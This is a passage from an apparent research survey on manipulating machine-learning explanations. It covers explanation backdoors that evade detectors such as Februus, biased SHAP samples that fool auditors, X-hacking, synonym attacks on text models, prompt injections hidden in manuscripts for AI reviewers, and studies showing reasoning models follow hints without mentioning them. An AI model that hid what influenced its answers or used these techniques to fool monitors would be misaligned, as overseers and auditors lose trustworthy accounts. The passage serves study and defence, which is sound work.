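| False explanation only | 91.0–91.8% | 81.6–89.3% still correct |
| Red herring | 91.7–91.8% | 100% changed to the attacker's label |
| Full disguise | 90.9–91.9% | 99.8–100% changed to the attacker's label |

The false maps closely matched their targets for Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM. Making gradient saliency highlight a large solid area was harder because it produces scattered specks. One model could hold four triggers, each with its own false map.

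Baniecki and Biecek describe an earlier backdoor, proposed by Viering and colleagues, in which the model gives false Grad-CAM maps by default and the trigger restores the true ones. According to Noppel, that attack added a channel to the network's last convolutional layer, so a recipient who expected a standard architecture could have spotted it. The later attack by Noppel and colleagues changed only the weights.

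Full disguise is most useful against software that uses explanations to find backdoors. Februus, a defence for image classifiers, cuts out the region that Grad-CAM highlights and paints in something plausible. This reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 6.3%, because Grad-CAM highlights the trigger. Against full disguise, Februus painted over the wrong part of the picture and the attack still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. SentiNet, which uses Grad-CAM to detect triggers, also failed. A classifier trained on SentiNet's measurements could separate images with the trigger from clean ones almost perfectly for the ordinary backdoor, but was at most 65% accurate for full disguise, where guessing would give 50%.

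### One person plants it and another uses it

Noppel and colleagues point out that full disguise makes no sense for malware, because an app labelled harmless would come with an explanation listing its malicious features. A red herring suits malware better. They tested one on a detector that examines an Android app's code and reports the features that mattered most to its decision. The trigger was a set of ten web addresses that rarely occur in real apps. Anyone who writes an app can put these addresses in its code, and they don't have to work because the detector never runs the app.

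The manipulated detector labelled every piece of malware with the trigger as harmless. An analyst who looked at the ten most important features would have seen, almost without exception, the ten most common features of harmless apps. On apps without the trigger, the detector's F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.679 to 0.672. But the share of flagged apps that were really malware fell from 66% to 57%, so a careful comparison with the original detector might have exposed the backdoor.

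The two parts of this attack require very different knowledge and access. Whoever plants the backdoor must control the training, choose an explanation method to fool, and tune the process until the model passes for a normal one. The malware author needs only a list of ten web addresses. They send no queries, know nothing about the weights, and could be an ordinary end user who submits an app for checking.

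The trigger also makes each use of the attack fast. Noppel reports that altering ten small images individually to fool Grad-CAM took about 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Stamping a pattern on ten images takes almost no time.

Pachl and colleagues are right that planting a backdoor takes a developer's knowledge and access, but the person who benefits may be an end user with neither. The end user still has to get the trigger from the person who planted the backdoor, and both need the backdoored model to be the one in use.

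### Models from strangers

The person who trains the model doesn't have to work for the organisation that uses it. According to Noppel, an attacker can publish or sell a manipulated model, offer training as a service, or break into a system and replace its model.

Publishing a model requires the least access. The weights of VGG19 and ResNet50 are public, as is the data that Heo and colleagues used to fine-tune them. An outsider with a suitable computer and the necessary skill can therefore do everything the lazy developer did and upload the result as an improved version, but getting the right organisation to download it is hard.

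The organisation would also have to use an explanation method that the attacker had prepared for, and an attacker can't prepare for every method a stranger might choose. Noppel and colleagues' backdoors mostly didn't transfer from one method to another, except to some extent between Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM. The researchers could fool gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM together by including all three in the loss, but accuracy on stamped images then fell to about 80% in the variant meant to leave predictions unchanged.

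Many organisations would also retrain a downloaded model on their own data, and it is unclear how much of the manipulation would survive. Heo and colleagues found that adding random noise to the weights didn't undo their manipulation, but this is a poor test of whether it would survive retraining. Fine-pruning, a method for removing ordinary backdoors, alternates training on clean data with removing parts of the network. Noppel calls it an open question whether such techniques also remove manipulated explanations.

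An organisation can protect itself from a doctored copy of a well-known model by downloading from the original source and comparing the files. This doesn't help when the model is supposed to differ from the original, as every model adapted to a new task does.

Outsourced training gives the attacker a much more reliable route. Noppel and colleagues note that companies commonly hand training to specialised platforms because it takes so much computing power. The client supplies the data and probably specifies the architecture, while the platform controls the loss, returns the weights and knows exactly who will use them. If the client checks only accuracy, a backdoored model will pass. Such a contractor is a developer with an insider's power, so the attack requires no wrongdoing by the client's own employees. Pachl and colleagues' warning about malicious insiders therefore has to extend to suppliers.

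### How far poisoned data can go

An attacker who can't control the training process may still be able to tamper with the training data. In their 2024 survey, Noppel and Wressnegger called the relevance of such poisoning to attacks on explanations an open research question. The one approach they cite surrounds the target examples with poisoned ones, which takes considerable effort and affects only a few cases.

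Misleading explanations are hard to produce by poisoning the training data, which normally contain images and labels but no explanations. Noppel and colleagues' backdoor uses an extra term in the loss to pull the explanations towards a target, and a poisoner can't add one. Thassilo Helmoldt tried to get around this in a 2024 master's thesis, which Noppel summarises. Helmoldt altered the training images so that the ordinary loss would push the weights in the same direction as the attacker's loss. This worked in some settings, but it required altering every image in the training set and optimising each batch for about 100 steps. It also failed if the victim used a different model of graphics card or put the batches in a different order, so the attacker would need so much control over training that they would hardly need to poison the data.

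Poisoning works better against LIME. One version of Makrut adds suitably labeled images, altered the way LIME alters them, to the training data, so the attacker doesn't have to change the training process.

Another way is to poison the data for the prediction only and forge the explanation later. Noppel describes a composite attack of this kind, which he and Wressnegger published in 2025:

1. Copy 1% of the training images, stamp a trigger on the copies, give them the label the attacker wants, and add them to the training set.
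2. Let the victim train the model in the normal way.
3. When the model is in use, stamp the trigger on an image and search for small changes to the other pixels that produce the desired explanation.

The attacker can choose a different false explanation for each image, which an explanation backdoor doesn't allow. All the images stamped with the trigger got the attacker's label. In one test the attacker tried to move the Grad-CAM relevance from the trigger to the opposite corner. The mean squared distance from the target map fell from 0.148 with the trigger alone to 0.025 after the search.

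But the search uses the gradients of the finished model. When Noppel and Wressnegger tested the same images on separately trained models with the same backdoor, the trigger still changed the prediction, but the distance from the target went back up to 0.145, so a poisoner without the weights had almost no control over the explanation.

Poisoning can also affect explanations by changing what the model does. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) examines attacks that add a small set of realistic records to the training data and shift the boundary between acceptance and refusal. A rejected loan applicant who would have needed to earn 35,000 for approval might then learn that they need 45,000. The attacker can target one person, a group or everybody. The advice is harmful but may be true of the poisoned model, so the attack is on the decisions at least as much as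 on the explanations.

How much data an outsider could poison depends on where the data come from. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned data, cites a finding that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web image dataset, by buying expired domains that the dataset still linked to. That is a hundredth of the share used in the composite attack, but it amounts to about 40,000 images, and the composite attack added only 500. It isn't clear whether the share or the number would matter more at that scale. Buying a domain requires money but no access to the organisation, so the prediction half of the composite attack may be open to outsiders. The explanation half still requires access to the model's weights, which an outsider would have only if the model were public.

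### Removing the backdoor

Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, proposed a defence against Noppel and colleagues' backdoors that requires no retraining. It replaces the network's batch normalisation layers. These common layers rescale the signals inside a network using averages stored during training, then multiply them by one learned number and add another. Kadir and colleagues compared attacked models with their originals and concluded that these learned numbers help to carry the backdoor. Their replacement layer drops the learned numbers and rescales the signals using only the images currently being processed.

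On CIFAR-10, the red-herring attack's success fell from 100% to about 1% for Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM when the attacker had used squared error to measure the distance between maps. Explanation error on stamped images fell from 0.35 to 0.04 for Grad-CAM and from 0.30 to 0.02 for Relevance-CAM. Accuracy on stamped images recovered to about 85%, below the original 91%.

The defence was much weaker for gradient saliency. When the attacker used structural dissimilarity instead of squared error, the explanation error on stamped images fell only from 0.50 to 0.40, and on clean images it rose from 0.22 to 0.40. On German traffic signs, full disguise still succeeded 57% of the time after the defence, and the network recognised only a quarter of the stamped signs correctly. The paper's headline figures, a 99% drop in attack success and a 91% drop in explanation error, don't apply to these cases.

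Only someone who holds the model and can replace its layers can use the defence. A company that downloaded the model or paid for its training can do this, but a customer or an auditor who can only send queries can't. The lazy developer could do it but has no reason to. The defence works best on batches of more than five images. Because the new layers use averages over the batch, the explanation of one image can depend on which others are processed with it.

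The defence also requires batch normalisation, which most transformers don't have. Kadir and colleagues found that networks trained without it were just as open to attack, so an attacker who publishes a model could choose an architecture that the defence doesn't cover. They also tried attacks that avoided batch normalisation's learned parameters in a network that had them, but accuracy on clean images fell to about 12%, which any buyer would notice. A better attacker might avoid that drop, and Noppel considers it an open question whether the defence would hold against someone who expected it.

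## Changing the data behind an explanation

An employee who can't retrain or replace a model may still control the records used to explain its outputs, such as the background sample that SHAP compares each person against.

### The people in the comparison

In a linear model with independent features, like the bank's, a feature with a weight of 2 and a value of 1 has a SHAP value of 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 if the background mean is 0. If the mean rises to 0.8, the SHAP value falls to 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4. If the feature is 1 for women and 0 for men, this change means replacing an all-male background with one that is 80% women. Every record in the new sample can be real, and SHAP's arithmetic is still correct.

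Small background samples are normal. For example, two of the main explainers in the SHAP software library draw 100 rows at random when they receive a larger dataset. The data clerk who supplies those 100 rows needs none of the model access that Pachl and colleagues assume a malicious insider has.

An end user has far less influence. In a dataset of 50,000 people, one person's record has a 0.2% chance of being among the 100 rows. If it is, changing its value from 0 to 1 moves the mean by 0.01 and the SHAP value in the example by 0.02. The user could move them further only if the form accepted absurd values, such as an income of a billion.

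### A biased sample that passes statistical tests

An auditor can catch a crudely biased sample by counting the women in it. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack meant to fool an auditor who checks more carefully.

In one scenario, a company's model gives one group lower scores than another, for example women lower than men. The auditor has everyone's score and sex, so the company can't deny the gap and instead claims that it comes from acceptable features, such as income. To test this, the auditor compares a sample of women with a background sample of men and uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features. For privacy, the company hands over only a few hundred full records, and it chooses which ones.

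The company can't shift the background mean for sex, because everyone in the background is a man. Instead it looks for men who make sex seem less important. Suppose a bank takes 20 points from women with low incomes and otherwise ignores both sex and income. A low-income woman and a low-income man differ only in sex, so SHAP attributes the whole 20-point gap to sex. A high-income man differs from her in two ways, and SHAP considers both orders of turning his record into hers:

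- If his sex changes first, nothing happens, and the change in income then costs 20 points.
- If his income changes first, nothing happens, and the change in sex then costs 20 points.

SHAP averages the two orders and gives sex and income 10 points each. A background of high-income men therefore halves the apparent effect of sex. This works only because the effect of sex depends on income. If the bank took 20 points from every woman, SHAP would attribute 20 points to sex whichever men the company picked.

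The attack automates the search for suitable men:

1. Draw the sample of women honestly, at random.
2. For each man, calculate the average SHAP value of sex when the women are compared with him.
3. Give each man a weight, so that men who make sex look unimportant are more likely to be picked.
4. Draw the background sample using those weights.
5. Run the auditor's likely tests on 100 such samples, and keep the strongest weighting that they catch less than 10% of the time.

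In step 3, the company chooses the weights ωⱼ that minimise β Σ ωⱼφⱼ + λW. φⱼ is man j's value from step 2, and β is 1 or −1, whichever makes the first term positive at the start. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the men's scores would have to move to turn the original distribution into the weighted one. A larger λ makes the sample harder to detect but hides less of the bias.

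The simulated auditor applied two tests to the scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the Wald test compares averages. Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks on models trained on four datasets, with 200 records in each sample.

| Dataset | Records | Feature to hide | Median cut in its SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,150 | Race | About 90% |
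| Marketing (a Portuguese bank) | 41,175 | Age | About 90% |
| Adult Income | 48,842 | Gender | About 50% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Share of white residents | About 50% |

Finding the weights took between 30 seconds and three minutes. Repeatedly drawing random samples for the same length of time and keeping the best one worked less well. The researchers also tried to hide gender, marital status and relationship at the same time in the income data. The importance of two of the three shrank considerably, but that of the third stayed about the same or grew slightly.

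The auditor's consistent failure to detect the fraud is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company had rehearsed against the same two tests and discarded any weighting they flagged too often. Both tests also examine only scores. In the bank example, every man has the same score, so the tests would find nothing, although the chosen men's incomes would look unusual compared with everyone else's. The auditor can't make that comparison because the company provides incomes only for the sample.

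A simple remedy would be for the auditor to pick the records. The auditor already has a list of everyone's scores, so it could choose 200 entries at random and ask for those people's details. The company would share no more personal data than before. To cheat, it would have to pass off one person's record as another's, which is forgery and much harder to explain away than an unlucky sample.

An analyst who can query the model and read the full dataset could attack a dataset with few columns without seeing the model's internals. The Marketing and Communities datasets have more than 15 features, which made the exact calculation too slow, so the researchers used a faster version of SHAP that reads the structure of tree-based models. They also had to modify the SHAP library to get a separate value for each pair of people, but their code is public.

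### Altering the records

An earlier paper, *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021), changed the values in the records instead of choosing among real records. It attacked partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw the plot for age, the software sets everyone's age to 30 and averages the predictions, then does the same for every other age. The result depends on the other columns in the dataset, so an attacker can distort the plot for age without altering any ages.

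One way to change the data behind an explanation is to use a genetic algorithm. It makes many copies of the dataset, adds random noise, swaps columns between copies and keeps the copies whose plots are closest to the one the attacker wants. This requires only the model's outputs. A second version, for neural networks, is faster but requires the model's gradients.

In one test, a model predicted heart attacks from 13 patient variables. The researchers could make the plot for age slope up or down by altering only resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate. They measured the shift in the data with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions, and reported averages of 0.027 and 0.021. These averages may understate the changes to those two variables, since the other 11 stayed the same.

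The type of model strongly affected how far the plot moved. On the researchers' scale, the largest shifts with the heart data were 2 for a linear model, 20 for a random forest, 501 for a neural network and 798 for a single decision tree. The small shift for the linear model makes sense because, without interactions between features, changing the other columns can move the plot up or down but can't change its shape.

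The researchers also manipulated the plot for sex, using one altered dataset to hide the model's use of sex and another to exaggerate it. An outsider could carry out the second attack. A competitor or campaigner with enough queries could assemble a misleading dataset, run the explanation privately and deceive readers by publishing it as evidence of discrimination. They would not need the model's weights or access to the company's data.

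Baniecki and Biecek (2022), in *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, extended the approach to SHAP and tested it on healthcare and financial data. The genetic algorithm did poorly when Laberge and colleagues tried it against their simulated auditor. It ignores correlations between columns, so it can produce records of unrealistic people, and it does not keep the altered data close to the original. The auditor soon detected it on the Marketing and Communities datasets. It was harder to detect on the income data, but after two and a half hours it had cut the SHAP value of gender by only about 15%.

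Baniecki and colleagues assume that the auditor never sees the original data. An auditor who could compare even a few rows with the source would catch altered values, but a biased selection of real rows would pass that check.

### Grouping ages into bands

Analysts often replace exact ages with bands such as "under 50" and "50 and over". Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) showed in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that this routine step can make age look less important.

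Suppose a model adds one point for each year of age, and the average age in the background data is 45. For Ann, who is 30, age contributes −15. An analyst then replaces every age under 50 with the median of that band, say 38, so Ann's age becomes 38. If the background average stays about the same, age now contributes about −7. The model hasn't changed, but the SHAP values now explain its output for a 38-year-old.

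In the paper's example from US census data, using 12 equal-width bands moved age from first to fifth place in one person's explanation and reduced its weight from 0.99 to 0.37. But the running text gives the original weight as −0.59 instead, so the exact drop is uncertain.

Hwang and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment. Their most striking result, that age can move by as many as 20 places in the ranking, comes from the kind that gives weaker evidence of manipulation. In those tests they retrained the model on each version of the data, so some of the change may correctly reflect a difference between the models. The dataset has only eight features, so age can move 20 places only if the ranking counts the categories within a feature separately.

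The attack experiments kept the model fixed and changed only the data given to SHAP. An optimiser tried 300 sets of age boundaries between 17 and 94 to find the set that pushed age furthest down SHAP's feature ranking. The optimised bands mostly lowered age's rank more than bands of equal width did, but their advantage over raw ages shrank as the number of bands grew.

The researchers required the explanations to keep a certain fidelity, which they define as the share of people for whom the contributions in the explanation add up to the model's actual decision. With two age bands, fidelity was 88.6% for predicting income and 94.4% for public health insurance. More than one in ten of the income explanations therefore pointed to the wrong decision.

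An auditor could apply a stricter test by checking whether SHAP's contributions add up to the gap between Ann's score and the average, as they should. In the banded explanation, they add up to the gap for someone eight years older. An auditor with Ann's original record and access to the model would find this eight-point discrepancy even if the decision was the same. In Hwang and colleagues' scenario, the auditor can't run this test because the company provides only data it has already prepared.

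They also merged Black and white people into one racial category in the insurance data. This brought the importance of race close to zero, and 98% of the explanations still fitted the decision. An auditor who read the list of categories would probably ask about this grouping, because it is hard to think of an innocent use for it, whereas age bands have many.

Ordinary banding may hide less than these results suggest. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on banded data and found that most SHAP explanations changed materially, while the ranking of features barely changed. Rerunning LIME changed its rankings more than banding did. Someone who wants to move a feature well down the ranking may therefore have to search for unusual bands, which is harder to defend than making a single conventional choice.

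### Searching for a model with the right explanation

An analyst can also mislead people by choosing which model to explain, even if the data is unaltered and SHAP is computed correctly. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) names this after p-hacking, which means running many statistical analyses and reporting only those with a significant result. An X-hacker trains many models of similar accuracy and reports one whose explanation supports the desired claim.

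This is possible because different features often carry the same information. If a loan form records time in the current job in both years and months, one model might use the years and another the months. Both would make the same decisions, but SHAP would attribute them to different columns. A bank could replace a model that uses sex with one that uses a column closely related to sex. The new explanation would correctly show that the model doesn't use sex directly, but the model might treat women no better than before.

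Sharma and colleagues tested this on 23 public datasets. For each, they trained a standard random forest as a baseline and noted its most important feature. They then looked for a model that was more accurate than the baseline but did not rank that feature in its top three. To do this, they ran auto-sklearn, a free tool that builds and compares models automatically, for an hour.

For about a third of the datasets, they found no qualifying models. For roughly another third, almost every more accurate model qualified. In those cases the baseline was unusual, and an honest analyst who picked the most accurate model would probably have reported the same thing as an X-hacker.

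The direction of an effect could also change. In heart disease data, several models that were more accurate than the baseline made greater height look protective, while others showed the opposite or no clear trend.

The researchers also built a tool that searches for models that are accurate and have a low SHAP value. Within an hour it found a suitable model for 15 of the 23 datasets, taking less than six minutes for 14 of them and 55 minutes for the other, a German credit dataset. The researchers describe the tool as about ten times faster than auto-sklearn, but they compared it with a run of fixed length whose results they examined only at the end.

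In a longer test of 92 important features, the search found no "defensible" model, meaning one with good accuracy compared with the baseline, for 20 of them. The researchers take this as a sign that those features resist X-hacking. But the search may have failed to match the baseline's accuracy for those 20, which is little evidence of how easily their explanations could change. The test also doesn't show that the other 72 can be made to look unimportant, because it measured only how low their SHAP values could go.

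Simulations supported the explanation based on shared information. Credit moved easily between two features that measured nearly the same thing, and less easily as the features became less similar. According to Sharma and colleagues, if all the features are independent, nobody can manipulate SHAP this way without changing the model's accuracy.

X-hacking takes the skills of an ordinary data analyst. Sharma and colleagues ran their experiments on a cluster with 192 processors, but the tools are free and the code is public. The analyst needs training data and the authority to decide which model gets reported or deployed, but doesn't need to edit the model's weights. Research on public data doesn't require that authority, since anyone can train models and publish one. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has used X-hacking outside their experiments.

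### Honest choice or manipulation

Honest analysts also choose background samples, sort ages into groups and compare models, so a choice that suits the analyst is weak evidence of manipulation. Goethals and colleagues cite research in which most developers used arbitrary rules, such as personal preference, to choose between conflicting explanations.

Even a setting that hides discrimination can have a good purpose. DiCE, a program that produces counterfactual explanations, lets its user list the features that an explanation may mention. If sex isn't on the list, the explanations will never reveal that a woman would have got a loan if she were a man. But a bank could reasonably leave sex off, because applicants can't act on advice to change it.

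Goethals and colleagues describe a provider that gives favoured applicants easy advice, such as asking for a slightly smaller loan, and tells unwelcome ones to make changes that are hard or impossible, such as altering their age. Because each piece of advice could be correct, someone would have to compare the groups to detect the difference.

To detect X-hacking, Sharma and colleagues propose that a reviewer train many plausible models on the same data and plot how important the feature in question is in each. A reported value at the extreme end of the range deserves suspicion. If one in ten equally accurate models ranks sex outside the top three features, an honest analyst would report such a model about one time in ten, so a single case is weak evidence. Three such reports in a row, on unrelated datasets with the same odds, would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. The method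 can't detect X-hacking when most good models already give the convenient answer, and its results depend on which models the reviewer considers plausible.

Honest analysis often differs from manipulation most clearly in when the analyst makes choices about the data and model. An analyst who fixes the age bands, the background sample and the rule for choosing a model before seeing any explanation can't have chosen them to produce a particular explanation. Sharma and colleagues suggest registering the analysis plan in advance, provided that it covers the whole range of models and settings. Goethals and colleagues want regulators to require disclosure of the explanation method and its settings. Disclosure makes it harder for a provider to change the method or settings from one customer to the next, but it doesn't reveal how many alternatives the provider tried and rejected.

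| Choice | Useful record | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Background sample | Who drew the rows, from which data, and the random seed | Draw a new sample from the full data |
| Values in the records | A dated copy of the original file | Compare rows with the source |
| Bands and categories | The boundaries, the reason for them and the date | Recompute the explanation with raw values |
| Model | Every model tried, with its accuracy and explanation | Train alternatives and compare them |
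| Explanation method | Every method and setting tried, including rejected results | Rerun with settings fixed in advance |

A dishonest analyst can leave things out of these records. For most of the datasets Sharma and colleagues tested, the search took only minutes, so the analyst could run it on a private computer and then repeat just the winning choice at work. The independent checks are more reliable, but they require the original data and either the model or permission to query it.

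## Changing a language model's stated reasons through the text it reads

Many AI systems take ordinary writing as input, such as a letter to a bank or a manuscript sent to a journal. The writer chooses every word the model will read, and doesn't need a program that submits thousands of altered pictures. Text therefore looks like the best way for someone without technical training to change a model's stated reasons.

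How well this attack works depends on the kind of explanation. Feature attributions can score the words in a text, just as they score the pixels in an image or the columns in a table. A large language model can also state its reasons in sentences.

### Swapping words for near-synonyms

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, attacked word scores like this:

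1. Remove each word in turn and see how far the prediction moves, which ranks the words by importance.
2. Take the most important word and try up to 50 near-synonyms.
3. Discard any version that changes the predicted label, the part of speech or too much of the meaning.
4. Explain each remaining version and keep the one whose word scores differ most from the original's.
5. Go on to the next word, and stop once half the words have changed.

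In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick". The model still classified the review as negative, but its confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57.

The search uses the model's predictions and explanations but computes no gradients itself. On one-sentence film reviews, with integrated gradients as the explanation method and fewer than 10% of the words changed, the rank correlation between old and new word scores was 0.65 for DistilBERT, a small language model. Picking at random among the acceptable versions gave a correlation of 0.80, so random picks came close to the drop of over 20% that the paper reports as its main finding. The LIME results are less certain because the paper prints the same numbers in two tables that should report different measurements. The attack also took a lot of computation with LIME, because each explanation required 500 altered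 texts. Trying 50 synonyms for one word could therefore take 25,000 calls to the model.

When the service supplies the explanations, the attack takes far fewer queries. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) used only the output scores and the explanation returned for each query. They tried 15 synonyms per word, which comes to roughly 120 queries for a 45-word news item with five words replaced, or more if some words have no useful synonym. AttaXAI used up to 50,000 queries for one image.

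The altered texts don't always keep the original meaning. In one news item, the correlation between the old and new explanations fell to −0.07 while the model's confidence hardly changed, but one of the supposed synonym swaps replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton".

Both attacks rely on a ready-made synonym list and a program that identifies parts of speech. Both are available for free, but they make mistakes that a person wouldn't. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) describes a dictionary that replaced "last", meaning "previous", with "endure". A fluent writer could choose better synonyms by hand, but would still need the queries to find out which ones change the explanation.

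Ivankay and colleagues also tested an attack that doesn't query the model about the texts it changes. They attacked half of their texts in the usual way, listed the most common replacements, and applied them to the other half. For film reviews, the list changed "film" to "cine" and "good" to "decent". Applying the list lowered the correlation between the old and new explanations. Anyone can do this with find-and-replace, but the researchers built the list by attacking all of their own models, so the results probably overstate how well it would work on an unfamiliar one. The list also changes "movie" to "cinematographic", which a reader would notice.

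Like noise on an image, these attacks spoil an explanation without letting the writer choose the false one.

### Making a model contradict itself

Early attacks on written explanations required expertise. In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) studied a model that predicts whether one sentence implies another and generates an explanation. Given a sentence about a man snowboarding in midair and the claim that he is outside in the snow, the model's explanation was that snowboarding is done outside, but when the claim was only that he is outside, its explanation was that snowboarding is not done outside.

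The researchers searched for such contradictions by training another model to work backwards from an explanation to a sentence that might produce it. They then fed it statements that contradicted the original explanations. This produced about 443 realistic contradictions from 9,824 test cases (4.5%). Three attempts to find contradictions by hand failed. The attacked model's label usually changed as well, because it derived the label from the explanation alone.

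### Hints that change the answer and go unmentioned

Newer language models respond to suggestions in plain English. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this research to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their written step-by-step reasoning (the chain of thought) didn't mention it.

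Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended the test to reasoning models, which write out lengthy reasoning before they answer. According to Young, the study added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions cases in which the reasoning denied that the question contained a hint.

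Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each type of hint pointing to a wrong option. If the answer switched to that option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged this. On average, a hint changed 20% to 45% of answers, depending on the model. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases overall, from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best.

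Those rates depend heavily on the judging method. Young used a second procedure that searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
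| What the grading software expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search counted any reference to what the professor believed, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on that belief. Reasoning can mention the professor and then present the answer as independent work, which probably explains much of the gap in that row.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention, and the model may have changed between the studies. Some switches may also be chance, since a model that reconsiders a hard question can choose the hinted option without being influenced by the hint. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, uses open-ended questions to make such chance matches less likely.

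The person who reads the explanation may see only the model's final answer, not its working. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint and searched both the working and the final answer for words connected with the hint. These words appeared only in the working in 55.4% of cases and in neither place in 11.8%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's final answers contained them. The search terms included common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which can turn up by coincidence, especially in the longer working. The percentages are therefore rough, but a reader who sees only the answer clearly misses a lot.

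A more elaborate hint wouldn't help an attacker. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found that all eleven models it tested sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them. This was rare with complex hints, except in Qwen3.5-122B. A model that has to work out what a hint means tends to do so in its written reasoning, where a reader can see it.

### When the hint comes from someone else

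Suppose the bank has a language model read applicants' letters and write a recommendation for a loan officer. An applicant could write that a respected adviser considers the loan safe. If this changes the recommendation, but the stated reasons include only income and missed payments, the applicant has misled the officer without knowing anything about the model. The hint experiments used exam questions, so they don't show how often this would work on loan recommendations.

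Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 models to take a position on questions such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. Either the user's message or material fetched by a software tool, such as emails or notes, contained a cue about what the user would like to hear. The researchers counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue. Averaged over the models, 43% to 58% of answers followed the cue, depending on where it appeared and how directly it stated the preference.

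They then calculated how often an answer followed the cue without the reasoning recording a decision to do so:

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those record the decision, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the cue without recording the decision. For all 15 models, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came through a tool. The increase matters because other people can write the emails and documents that a tool fetches. But the cues here described the user's own preferences, so the evidence about a hostile sender is indirect.

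### Whether an unmentioned hint is an attack on the explanation

A hint that changes a model's answer but leaves its stated reasons looking normal resembles an explanation-preserving attack in Noppel and Wressnegger's scheme. However, the writer of the hint does nothing to disguise its influence, and benefits because the model ordinarily omits the hint from its stated reasons.

Models also give incomplete reasons when nobody is trying to influence them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined the reasoning of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary user prompts. One prompt asked for a historical timeline in which Wilson was not neutral. In 27 of 30 attempts, the model did not mention in its reasoning how it would portray him. In the other three, it stated in its reasoning that he was neutral, as a fact, without mentioning that the prompt had asked for the opposite.

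*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The argument has some merit, since any short explanation leaves things out, and the steps it does include may still have mattered. But if the adviser's opinion decided the case, an explanation that omits it leaves the loan officer unaware of the deciding reason.

### Instructions hidden in manuscripts

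Some peer reviewers use language models to assess scientific papers, and some authors have hidden instructions to those models in their manuscripts, in white or microscopic type. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 examples in public preprints. Ten were requests for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three were attempts to dictate the model's reasons as well as its verdict, with a detailed outline of the review that included the strengths to mention.

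An author needs almost no knowledge or access to hide an instruction in a paper. They don't have to know the model, query it or have an account on the review system, and any word processor can produce white text. They submit the paper in the normal way, and an editor or human reviewer reads the result. The author usually can't see whether the instruction worked, but could practise on a public chatbot.

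Experiments suggest that instructions hidden in a paper often influence the reviews that language models write. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of this research, cites controlled studies in which hidden instructions raised the ratings and reduced the number of weaknesses reported. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), researchers inserted such instructions after the conclusions of papers, which strongly influenced the written reviews from every system they tested.

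One of those systems, AgentReview, hardly changed its scores. The researchers attribute this to its scoring, which puts almost every paper between 4 and 6. An editor comparing scores would have seen little wrong, although the instruction had affected the stated reasons. This is close to an attack that changes only the explanation, though it happened by accident.

Authors can change a language model's review of their paper without hiding instructions in the text. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) describes edits that change only a paper's presentation, such as restating existing content more formally and assertively. In one example, edits that added no experiments or theoretical results raised the score from 3 to 6 out of 10. Of the six weaknesses in the original review, three disappeared, including one that was now listed as a strength, and the other three became milder. The line between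 good writing and manipulation is hard to draw here, and a journal could hardly ban confident writing.

Most of these cases were dual attacks, which changed both the verdict and the reasons. A favourable review tends to list fewer weaknesses, so much of the change in the reasons may follow from the change in the score. These attacks mislead the editor about the paper at least as much as about the model.

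### Changing the reasons but not the verdict

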